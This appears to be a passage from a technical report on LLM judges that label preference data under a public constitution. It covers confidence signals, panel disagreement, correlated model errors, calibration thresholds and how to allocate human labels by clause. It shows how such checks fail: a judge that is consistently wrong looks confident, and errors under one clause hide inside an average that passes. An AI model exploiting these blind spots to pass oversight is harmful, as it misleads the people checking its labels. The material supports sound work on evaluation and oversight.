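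Qi and colleagues looked for errors in the judge's written reasoning. When a judge is wrong about a fact, its intermediate steps often contradict its verdict. Their method, VERDI, therefore measures the share of steps that agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings are, and whether quotations appear in the source. A small statistical model combines these measures with simple features such as length. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, VERDI's AUROC was between 0.717 and 0.910 on three public fact-checking tests, while the AUROC of the judge's word probabilities was at most 0.523.

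In another test, GPT-5.4-mini checked whether generated text gave the details of a job correctly, and was right 83.7% of the time. VERDI flagged 22.9% of its verdicts, and these contained 87.7% of its errors, so about 62% of the flagged verdicts were wrong. Routing by a well-calibrated judge's own probability can reach only roughly 50%, so the judge's reasoning contained information that its probability lacked. The method suits factual questions because each step of the reasoning can be checked. On a question about whether text promised too much, VERDI's AUROC with GPT-4.1-mini was 0.459, compared with 0.735 for the judge's stated confidence.

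### Comparisons that depend on values

None of these experiments had a judge apply principles written by the public, and the closest evidence suggests that a judge's confidence would be less reliable with such principles. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, bidirectional entropy had an AUROC of 0.648 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.689 for Qwen2.5-14B. Each judge's AUROC was higher on all three main benchmarks.

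Judges also agree with people less when the criterion is subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective criteria.

A higher error rate would be manageable if a judge's confidence fell along with its accuracy. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that some leading models stay confident even when they disagree with most people. On moral dilemmas, people's choices were close to evenly split far more often than those of Claude 4.5 and GPT models (0.6 for people and at most 0.2 for these models, on the study's measure). Two other models matched the human figure, but their indecision seemed to come from randomness rather than from recognising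 a hard dilemma.

Hsiao's results are more encouraging. On summaries, experts agreed closely about factual consistency and much less about relevance. The judges' confidence scores matched expert ratings less well as the criterion became more subjective, but the decline was smaller with the warning and the two-sided argument. The same happened on 800 responses rated by a separate crowd. Low confidence on more subjective criteria may also reflect disagreement among people, which a single rater cannot resolve.

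### Why a misread clause looks easy

The signals from a single judge mostly measure whether it is consistent with itself: whether one label has most of the probability, whether the choice stays the same when the order of the responses changes, whether repeated runs agree, and whether the reasoning supports the verdict. Consistency is good evidence against a lucky guess, but a judge can be consistently wrong.

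Suppose most participants who voted for clause 23 wanted a response to weigh the evidence, but the judge takes "balanced" to mean equal space for each side. Given the two responses about a basic income, it prefers the evenly divided Response A. It gives A a probability of 0.93 whether A comes first or second, so the entropy score is only 0.25. Further samples agree, and the judge's reasoning is correct that A gives both sides the same space. None of these checks detects the mistake because the judge misinterprets the clause in the same way each time.

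A judge can be well calibrated across the whole dataset and still be overconfident on one group of comparisons. Suppose it reports 0.90 confidence on each of 1,000 comparisons, 50 of which fall under clause 23. If it gets 874 of the other 950 right and 26 of the 50, it is right on 900 overall and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it is right on only 52% of the comparisons under clause 23.

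*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known biases as poor calibration within a group of comparisons. For example, a judge that favours responses from its own model family is overconfident whenever the pair includes such a response. The paper's method adjusts confidence to match accuracy within many groups at once, including some that nobody specified in advance. On several sets of human preferences, it reduced these errors and made the judges' predictions more accurate. A clause could serve as one of the groups, although the study's groups concerned biases in general preference judgements.

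Asking the judge to check its own work is unlikely to help. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) describe a judge that accepted a claim that Steve Carell had voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it a well-documented fact, though the actor was Johnny Depp. They also measured what share of a judge's verdicts on difficult factual questions a router could accept while keeping errors below 20%. The share was 5% at first, 7% after the judge reviewed its own verdicts, and 74% once the judge could consult web search results. Part of the last increase came from the new prompt, which reached 57% without search results.

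A web search cannot establish what the participants meant by "balanced". People have to supply that information, for instance by labelling examples for the judge's instructions, as in Simulated Annotators, or by checking a few comparisons under the clause. If the judge's confidence of 0.90 were accurate for clause 23, raters should agree with it on about 18 of 20 comparisons. If the agreement rate were 52%, they would agree on about 10.

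## What does disagreement among several judges show?

A judge that misreads a clause the same way every time looks confident, but another judge may read the clause differently. Some projects therefore have a panel of judges label each comparison, and send it to a person unless the vote is unanimous. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version with three judges, in which a unanimous verdict counts as high confidence and a 2–1 split as medium. A unanimous vote is less reliable the more often the judges make the same mistakes.

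### Query by committee

The idea comes from active learning. In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same labelled data and asking for the next label where the models disagree most. In the simplest version, two models both fit every label so far, so when they disagree about an example, its label will rule one of them out.

Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, explain what a committee of classifiers adds to a single model's confidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time. A classifier trained on many flips will always predict heads and be wrong 45% of the time. Its confidence is low, but more training will not help. Several such classifiers would all predict heads, so a method based on committee disagreement would not select more flips for labeling. Committee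 disagreement is meant to identify epistemic uncertainty, the ignorance that more labels can reduce. A single model's low confidence also includes aleatoric uncertainty, such as chance or real disagreement among people, which more labels cannot remove.

The usual measure of disagreement is vote entropy, which Engelson and Dagan (1996) used in *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora*. If k judges vote and V(c) of them choose label c, then

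D = −(1 / ln k) × Σ (V(c)/k) ln (V(c)/k),

where the sum runs over the labels that got at least one vote. A unanimous vote scores 0. With three judges, a 2–1 split scores 0.58. With five, a 4–1 split scores 0.31 and a 3–2 split 0.42, so scores from panels of different sizes are not comparable. When there are only two labels, vote entropy simply ranks comparisons by the size of the majority. A three-judge panel therefore has just two levels, and if there are more split votes than the human budget covers, the router needs another signal to choose among them.

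Engelson and Dagan tested committees on tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on. When a committee selected the examples for people to label, their program reached 92.6% accuracy on ambiguous words after 18,000 to 25,000 of them had been labelled, compared with 98,000 without selection. A committee of two did as well as larger ones. The committee members were variants of one model that learned from every new label, so they disagreed mainly where labels were scarce. The judges in a panel, by contrast, are finished models whose training data overlap to an unknown extent, and they may not disagree where they lack relevant training data.

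### Three judges that each err 30% of the time

Suppose three judges each label 30% of comparisons wrongly. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The judges agree on 37% of comparisons, and about 7% of those labels are wrong (0.027/0.37). They disagree on the other 63%, which go to people.

If the judges share all their errors, every vote is unanimous, 30% of the labels are wrong, and no comparison reaches a person. For a case in between, suppose the judges are right or wrong together on 40% of comparisons and err independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.4.

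| Correlation between judges' errors | Unanimous votes | Unanimous labels that are wrong | Comparisons sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 7% | 63% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 22% | 38% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 0% |

If the judges on a panel rarely disagree, they may be accurate or they may be making the same mistakes. A team can't distinguish these cases by counting split votes.

In this example, the majority is also right on 70% of split votes, whatever the correlation. If raters are right 80% of the time, each label they give on a split vote raises the expected number of correct labels by only 0.1. The same raters added 0.3 per label in the earlier example with 100 human labels, where a single judge was right on half of the routed comparisons. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which makes a split vote a better sign of error than it is here, but a project with 500 human labels and 6,300 split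 votes would still have to choose carefully which ones to send to raters.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions from one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

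On the leaderboards, models from the same company tended to share more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. A panel of stronger models should make fewer mistakes, but its judges may share more of those that remain.

These percentages do not carry over directly to comparisons, which have only one wrong label. Two judges that are both wrong about a comparison always agree, so it matters how often they are wrong about the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. In most of the tests, the models judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli also tested the models on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench.

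If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On RewardBench, the correlation φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth no more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3 votes. On the main set of sentence pairs, nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes and five were worth 1.96. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94.

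Judges of different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with three language models that assessed the same responses against the same written criteria. On the mistakes Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Using one of these models to check Jev would therefore have exposed very few of its confident mistakes.

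Some pairs of models are much more independent than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on graduate-level science questions. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, the share on which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across the pairs.

Judges from different companies do not always make more independent errors than judges from the same company. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to label e-commerce data. The average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 combinations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. A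 team can measure these correlations on its own comparisons if people have labelled a few hundred of them. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items.

### Panels made from one model

Giving one model several prompts is a cheaper way to build a panel than using several models. *SynthAVE* found that adding a prompt helped little compared with adding a model family, as its correlations would suggest. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding analysed the work of 53 graduate students who each wrote their own prompts and ran a model 50 times per question. On 28% of the difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question. When at least 80% of one student's runs gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

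Varying the prompt can still reveal some uncertainty, as Simulated Annotators did in the previous section, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes with every version of the prompt.

### Is a panel a better trigger than one judge?

Panels first became popular as a way to get more accurate labels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues found that a panel of smaller, varied models did better than a single large judge across six datasets. But Kohli's panel scored 92.7% on RewardBench, below its best member's 95.5%. A team would need human labels to know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a team that has none. With labels, it may do better to train a judge. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on such preferences was more accurate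 than the majority vote of eight untrained judges.

Routing by disagreement depends on whether the split votes contain the errors. On Kohli's main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the vote was unanimous on 319, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, compared with 63.1% of the majority labels on the other 681. Sending every split vote to people would therefore have given them about 90% of the panel's errors to review, but they would have had to label 68% of the items.

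These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.65 for a signal that records only whether the vote was unanimous. Swapping the order of the responses, which takes two runs of one judge, did at least as well in the tests described earlier. The tasks differed, and the size of the majority would probably rank errors better than unanimity alone. Still, the results give little reason to expect nine judges to find errors better than one judge run twice with the order swapped.

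*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared one model's uncertainty with disagreement among several models as signals of human disagreement, using images that many people had labelled. One model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 to 0.55 with human disagreement, depending on the dataset and measure, and disagreement among models did only modestly better. However, the study tested how well these signals identify images that people disagree about, and a model can also be wrong about an image on which people agree.

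A second judge can also supply a finer signal than a vote. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a method that feeds the first model's answer to a second model and records how low a probability the second model assigns to it. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, so the check takes little compute. The resulting score could rank comparisons that would all split a three-judge panel 2–1.

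### Weak judges or unclear wording?

None of these studies tested panel routing on principles written by the public. A split vote under such a principle may mean that some judges are too weak to apply it, or that its wording supports more than one label. A stronger judge can fix the first problem. If the wording is unclear, strong judges may still disagree, and a rater who breaks the tie is choosing what the principle means.

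One way to tell whether a rule's wording causes disagreement is to keep the same judge and change the wording. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under 12 different instructions, such as to read it narrowly or broadly, and measured disagreement as the entropy of the 12 verdicts. Another model then rewrote the rule to reduce the disagreement. For a rule that responses must "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average entropy was 0.413. When the rule instead told responses to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", it fell to 0.033. The judge and the 5,000 test conversations were the same, so the wording must have caused most of the disagreement.

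Rewriting a rule can also reduce disagreement by making the rule less demanding. One original rule required responses to discourage and oppose torture, while its replacement only prohibited promoting or condoning it. A soup recipe that doesn't mention torture clearly meets the new rule but arguably not the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but participants who vote for a public clause approve its particular wording and might not accept the replacement.

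A team can also keep the wording fixed and switch to stronger judges. If the stronger judges agree where the weaker ones split, the weaker judges were probably the problem. The team should still check some of the new labels against human ones, because strong models can share mistakes.

Disagreement can come from both the judges and the wording of the rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that change their verdict on a rule when they see it alongside other rules. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, found that a response recommending melatonin for a 10-year-old broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules. Training a judge reduced these inconsistencies, as did rewriting the rules without changing the judge. A panel's judges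 should therefore all see a rule in the same context, because otherwise a split vote may reflect differences in the surrounding rules.

For clause 23 ("balanced and objective information"), a team could state each possible reading and ask the panel again. Suppose three judges split 2–1 in favour of Response A, which gives both sides of the basic income debate equal space. All three choose Response A when told that "balanced" means equal space, and all three choose Response B when told that it means weighing the evidence. The judges can evidently apply the clause once they know what it means, so the wording caused the split. If the judges remain split under both readings, either some of them are weak or the responses are too close to separate.

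The same test is worth running on some unanimous votes. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules broadly, so judges from different companies may well share a reading that the public did not intend. If all three judges assume that "balanced" means equal space, A wins 3–0 and the comparison is not sent to a human rater. But if the label changes to B when the team states the other reading, the vote depended on an assumption that only people can confirm.

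## How many comparisons must people label to keep errors below a chosen rate?

Confidence scores and split votes rank comparisons by how likely the judge is to be wrong, but a team still has to set a threshold for sending them to people. One way is to choose the highest error rate it will accept among the judge's labels, find the loosest threshold that meets this target, and send people every comparison that falls short of the threshold. For chatbot conversations in the main experiments, people had to label between 42% and 75% of the comparisons under a 10% target, and more than 90% under a 5% target.

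### From a target to a threshold

Badshah and colleagues used four open models as judges on MT-Bench and accepted every label given with a confidence of 0.90 or above. Between 18% and 25% of the accepted labels were wrong. If the judges' confidence had matched their accuracy, so that labels given with 0.90 confidence were right 90% of the time, the expected error rate would have been at most 10%.

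A team can instead measure the errors on a calibration set, a sample of comparisons labelled by people, and lower the threshold until 10% of the accepted labels in the sample are wrong. But the judge may, by chance, make fewer errors on the sample than on other comparisons. Jung and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. They split the data randomly into calibration and test sets 1,000 times, and the accepted labels reached the intended 90% agreement with people in only 47.5% of the splits.

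Their own method adds a safety margin through fixed-sequence testing. The team chooses a target error rate α and an acceptable chance δ of exceeding it, which Jung and colleagues set at 0.1. The software starts with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the calibration labels that meet it and the errors among them. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate that would still give at least a δ chance of so few errors. If the bound is no higher than α, the software lowers the threshold a little and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

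Suppose 200 calibration labels pass a threshold and the target error rate is 10%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 14 or fewer errors would be about 9%, which is low enough for a judge with 14 errors to pass. The chance of 15 or fewer would be about 14%, which is too high. The judge therefore needs a measured error rate of 7% or lower to meet the 10% target. The margin is wider when few labels pass the threshold, and even a judge with no errors needs at least 22 labels that pass it.

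Badshah and colleagues use a less demanding rule in SCOPE, which they took from *LEC* (2025), a paper on selective prediction. Each accepted label in the calibration set adds to a running sum, and the software picks the loosest threshold at which

Σ (Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1,

where Eᵢ is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a 10% target, a correct label counts −0.1 and a wrong one +0.9. With 200 accepted labels, 15 errors give 185 × (−0.1) + 15 × 0.9 = −5, which passes. Twenty errors give 0, which fails, and 19 is the most that can pass. The sum has to reach −1 rather than 0 to leave room for the next comparison, which would add 0.9 if the judge accepted it and got it wrong.

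SCOPE can use the smaller margin because its guarantee is weaker. Fixed-sequence testing gives a team a 90% chance that the threshold from its own calibration set meets the target. SCOPE's error rate meets the target on average over many calibration sets, so a single project can exceed it. When Badshah and colleagues used Skywork-Critic as the judge on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many splits probably exceeded 10%.

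SCOPE's proof is also in some doubt. Lowering the threshold can increase or decrease the sum, depending on whether the newly accepted labels are right. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee for a finite calibration set does not cover sums that behave this way, and uses a weaker one that holds as the set grows. In practice, SCOPE's average error on the three main benchmarks was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

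### The share left for people

For each benchmark, Badshah and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons for calibration and 1,000 for testing. They ranked the comparisons by bidirectional entropy, the score that combines both orders of the responses. The table gives the share of comparisons each judge kept at a 10% target.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
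| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

On MT-Bench, the 7B judge would leave 75.4% of comparisons for people to label, and the 70B judge would leave 45.7%. RewardBench requires far fewer human labels because its comparisons are easier. The 32B judge was right on 89.4% of them with no threshold, so people would have to label only 1.7% to reach the target.

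At a 5% error target, the 7B judge labelled 1.8% of MT-Bench comparisons and 5.2% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the 70B judge labelled 7.2% of MT-Bench comparisons. People had to label the rest. At a 20% target, the 7B judge labelled 80.2% of MT-Bench comparisons and the 70B judge labelled 95.0%. But the 70B judge's error rate was only 23.3% when it labelled everything, so a 20% target is barely an improvement for that judge.

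These comparisons concern general chatbot quality, and comparisons based on public principles may well be harder to judge. On the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, the 7B judge kept 13.9% of comparisons at a 10% error target, and the 14B judge kept 20.0%. On JudgeBench, they kept 2.3% and 11.4%.

People also have to label the calibration set. If there are N comparisons, n of them in the calibration set, and the judge has coverage c on the rest, then

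human labels = n + (1 − c)(N − n).

The earlier project had 10,000 comparisons and a budget of 500 human labels. With 200 calibration labels, the 70B judge had a coverage of 49.9% on MT-Bench. At that coverage, the project would need 200 + 0.501 × 9,800, or about 5,110 human labels, about ten times its budget. With the 7B judge, it would need about 7,710. Even in the best case, the 32B judge on RewardBench, it would need about 630.

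Using too few calibration labels increases the total number of labels people must provide. With 50 calibration labels, the 70B judge's coverage on MT-Bench was 36.0%, and the total is about 6,420. With 500, coverage was 54.1% and the total is about 4,860. Going up to 1,000 hardly raised coverage, so the extra calibration would add more labels than it saved.

The target applies only to the kept set. These systems abstained on the comparisons they were unsure about, and nobody collected new human labels for them. In their later paper on factual answers, Badshah and colleagues describe flagging such cases for human review, but a footnote explains that they did not implement it. Suppose raters are right on 80% of the comparisons that the 70B judge passes on from MT-Bench. The share of wrong labels in the final dataset is

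0.543 × 0.10 + 0.457 × 0.20 = 0.146,

or 14.6%. To keep the whole dataset at 10%, the raters would have to be right on 90% of the comparisons that the judge found hardest.

A team also has to check which comparisons a stated error rate covers. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits the judge's errors as a share of all comparisons, including those it declined. A judge that accepts half of the comparisons and gets 18% of those wrong has an error rate of 9% on this measure, so it could meet a 10% target that it would fail under SCOPE. The looser measure is reasonable if the raters are nearly always right, because it then roughly matches the error rate of the finished dataset.

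Cheng and colleagues also adapted the method to panels of judges. Different models spread their scores over different ranges. In one example, a suitable threshold was about 0.05 for one judge and 0.20 for another, so with a single shared threshold the first judge would rarely vote. They therefore calibrate each judge separately to find the ratio between the thresholds, then raise or lower them all together until the panel's majority vote meets the target.

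### Passing comparisons through several judges

A comparison that one judge declines can go to another judge before it goes to a person. In Cascaded Selective Evaluation, Jung and colleagues start with the cheapest judge, Mistral-7B. The comparisons it declines go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those that GPT-3.5-turbo also declines go to GPT-4-turbo. Only comparisons that all three decline would need a human label. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, calibrated on the comparisons that the earlier judges declined. Each judge is allowed at most a δ/3 chance of missing the target, so the chance that any of the three misses it is at most δ.

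On TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade labelled 55.7% of comparisons and left 44.3% for people. It met the target in 90.8% of splits, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% when δ is 0.1. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it labelled 63.2% of comparisons, and GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of those labels.

Jung and colleagues also replaced GPT-4-turbo with Mixtral-8×7B, a weaker open model, and set the target at 80% agreement on Chatbot Arena. The weaker cascade labelled 68.3% of comparisons and the stronger one 77.6%. Both met the target with about the same reliability. Weaker judges therefore need not make the kept labels worse, but they leave more for people to label, 3,170 of every 10,000 comparisons instead of 2,240. The weaker cascade cost 12.6% as much as having GPT-4-turbo label everything, compared with 21.5% for the stronger one, but the 930 extra human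 labels would almost certainly cost more than that saves.

Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with fixed-sequence testing for single judges on MT-Bench. At a 10% target, fixed-sequence testing gave coverage of 17.1% to 22.6%, while SCOPE gave 24.6% to 54.3%. Part of the difference comes from how they scored confidence for fixed-sequence testing. They counted the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, so in effect only unanimous votes could pass.

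A cascade can also run during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model for most pairs and send the uncertain ones to a stronger LLM judge rather than to people.

### Do newer judges need less help?

The judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cascade with Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, a more recent open model from OpenAI. It targeted 85% agreement, with the same δ of 0.1.

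| Dataset | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 34.1% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 90.2% |
| TL;DR | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 31.0% | 46.9% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not track errors, so a stricter threshold does not always leave fewer mistakes. They trained a small network to rank the judges' labels better, using about 3,000 extra examples for each dataset. On HH-RLHF, which is the closest of the four datasets to a constitution for chatbot behavior, this raised coverage to 36.9% and the success rate to 51.6%. People would still have had to label 63% of the comparisons, and the kept labels would have missed the target in almost half of the splits.

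*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested more recent judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on a different task, assessing records of AI agents' work. At a 10% target, four of the six setups with leading models had no usable threshold on either of two sets of tasks. The strongest reasoning model covered 70.4% of the first set but none of the second. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained for this task covered 58.5% of the first and about 30% of the second, at roughly a hundredth of the computing cost. A team that can train a small judge may therefore get more from it than from a leading general model.

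More capable judges still need thresholds for preferences too. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each matched the reference label on 75% of 40 comparisons about helpfulness, and on 50% to 80% of the comparisons in three other samples. Estimates from samples this small could easily be off by 10 points, but the 25% error rate on helpfulness is close to the 70B judge's error rate on MT-Bench.

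A threshold calibrated on pairs may also fail when the judge picks from a longer list. With more options, the judge spreads its probability more thinly, and its confidence becomes a poorer guide to its errors. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on choosing the best of ten responses, with a target of 81% agreement. A single threshold met the target in at most 79% of splits. Li and colleagues then had the judge narrow the ten responses to a shortlist that should contain people's choice at least 90% of the time, then pick from it or abstain. This method met the target in at least 95% of splits, and the judge picked a response in 64% to 72% of cases. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, that share was only 40% to 49%.

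### When the calibration set misleads

All of these guarantees require the calibration set to resemble the comparisons that come later. Formally, the old and new comparisons must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistical pattern. Badshah and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by calibrating on RewardBench and applying the threshold to MT-Bench. With a 10% target, the four judges' error rates were between 15.7% and 19.3%. When the benchmarks were swapped, the error rates were only 3.5% to 5.3%, so the judges abstained on many comparisons they could have labelled.

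Changing the chatbot may do less harm than changing the task. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of chatbots and tested on another, the cascade still met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits, with 55.4% coverage. This is reassuring for a project whose chatbot changes during training, but less helpful to a team that wants to calibrate on ordinary helpfulness data and then apply the threshold to public clauses.

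Ties are another difference between the experiments and real data. Badshah and colleagues dropped comparisons that people had labeled as ties, and the TL;DR and Chatbot Arena data in Jung and colleagues' tests had no tie label. On their third dataset, Auto-J, which did have one, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only 63.2% of comparisons, and the cascade covered 42.6% at an 80% target. Jung and colleagues suspect the ties were responsible. Under a constitution, two responses will often satisfy a clause equally well, so ties may be common.

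The human labels in the calibration set can be wrong too. Badshah and colleagues tested this by flipping some of them at random, with a target error rate of 10%. With 5% of the labels flipped, the 70B judge's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 2.2%. A flipped label usually makes a correct judge look wrong, so with 10% flipped, even a perfect judge would appear to have a 10% error rate. The judge labels that were kept remained accurate, but people would have had to label nearly all the comparisons.

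Under clause 23 ("balanced and objective information"), a single rater could easily differ from a large panel on more than 10% of comparisons. Random labeling errors are also safer than errors the raters share with the judge. If both misread a clause in the same way, the judge's errors will be counted as correct, and the threshold will be too loose.

### A failing clause inside a passing average

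A guarantee for the kept set as a whole says nothing about any one clause. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of the comparisons under a few clauses, which make up 5% of the kept set, and on 8.4% of the rest. Its overall error rate is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.084 ≈ 0.10,

so it meets a 10% target. If the kept set has 5,000 comparisons, 250 fall under the failing clauses and 100 of those have the wrong label.

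The public constitution has 75 clauses, so if the software draws them equally often, each applies to about 1.3% of comparisons. The judge could get every comparison under one clause wrong and still meet the 10% target, provided its error rate on the others was no more than about 8.8%. The chatbot would then learn the opposite of what the people who proposed that clause asked for, even though the team's reported error rate was correct.

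Routing by confidence can make this worse. A judge that consistently misreads clause 23 would keep most comparisons under that clause and send about half of the others to human raters. Clause 23 would then make up roughly twice its normal share of the comparisons the judge keeps.

The calibration set is unlikely to reveal the problem, because 200 labels spread over 75 clauses leave only two or three for each. Setting a separate threshold for each clause would prevent results on the other clauses from masking one clause's errors. But at a 10% target, SCOPE's rule would require at least 10 accepted calibration labels per clause, or 750 in all, which exceeds the project's budget of 500.

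## Can the human budget be assigned by clause?

A team with too few labels to set a separate threshold for every clause can still send human raters more comparisons from the clauses its judge applies badly. A clause's difficulty is the judge's error rate on comparisons under that clause. Routing by difficulty can catch errors that routing by confidence misses, because a judge that misapplies a clause may be confident each time. But finding the difficult clauses also uses labels. Nobody appears to have tested clause-based routing on a constitution, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and studies of related tasks.

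### One hundred labels and two clauses

Suppose the judge gets 10% of the 900 comparisons under clause A wrong, and 40% of the 100 under clause B. It makes 90 + 40 = 130 errors, so its accuracy is 87%. Human raters err 15% of the time under both clauses, and the budget is 100 human labels.

If the team picks comparisons at random, about 90 of the human labels go to clause A, where people do worse than the judge. Those labels remove 9 errors and add 13.5. The 10 labels that go to clause B remove 4 errors and add 1.5. Overall, the dataset ends up with 2 more errors than it had before human labeling.

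| Use of the 100 labels | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Random comparisons | 89.5% | 62.5% | 86.8% |
| All on clause B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% |

Using all the labels on clause B removes 25 errors. Overall accuracy rises by only 2.5 points, but the change is large for the people who proposed clause B, because the judge had been applying it only slightly better than chance.

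Routing by confidence could reduce total errors further. If the judge were wrong on half of the 100 comparisons it was least sure about, human labels for those 100 would remove 35 errors. Clause routing is better when the judge makes its errors under B with high confidence.

The gain also depends on how accurate people are under clause B. If they are wrong 35% of the time, the 100 labels remove only 5 errors. That is a realistic worry, because models can disagree with people on the same questions that divide people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared human and model answers to 14 questions about styles of legal reasoning. The five questions where people agreed with each other most were also the five where models agreed with people most. On the two where people agreed least, about 51% and 53% of the time, models agreed with them 48% and 54% of the time.

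### Why a clause is hard

The simplest cause is a vague term. Clause 71 of the public constitution requires the judge to choose the "most worthwhile" response, and clause 74 the "most acceptable" one. He et al. cite both phrases as giving no clear guidance. A human label settles one such comparison, but the next rater may have a different idea of what is worthwhile.

Conflict between clauses is harder to see. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) took comparisons from two sets of human preferences about chatbot responses and sorted them by whether the relevant principles all favoured one response (consensus), favoured different ones (conflict) or favoured neither (indifference). *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws attention to how much of the data fell under conflict or indifference, where the labeller has to decide which principle matters.

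In the public constitution, clause 31 favours the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", and clause 66 rules out advice on unlawful acts. Suppose two users ask how to forge a doctor's note. If the software draws clause 31 for the first and clause 66 for the second, the judge prefers the detailed instructions in the first case and the refusal in the second. Neither comparison is hard and the judge is confident in both, but the reward model trains on contradictory labels. Extra human labels would not help, because raters who see the same single clause would produce the same contradiction, so somebody has to decide which clause takes priority.

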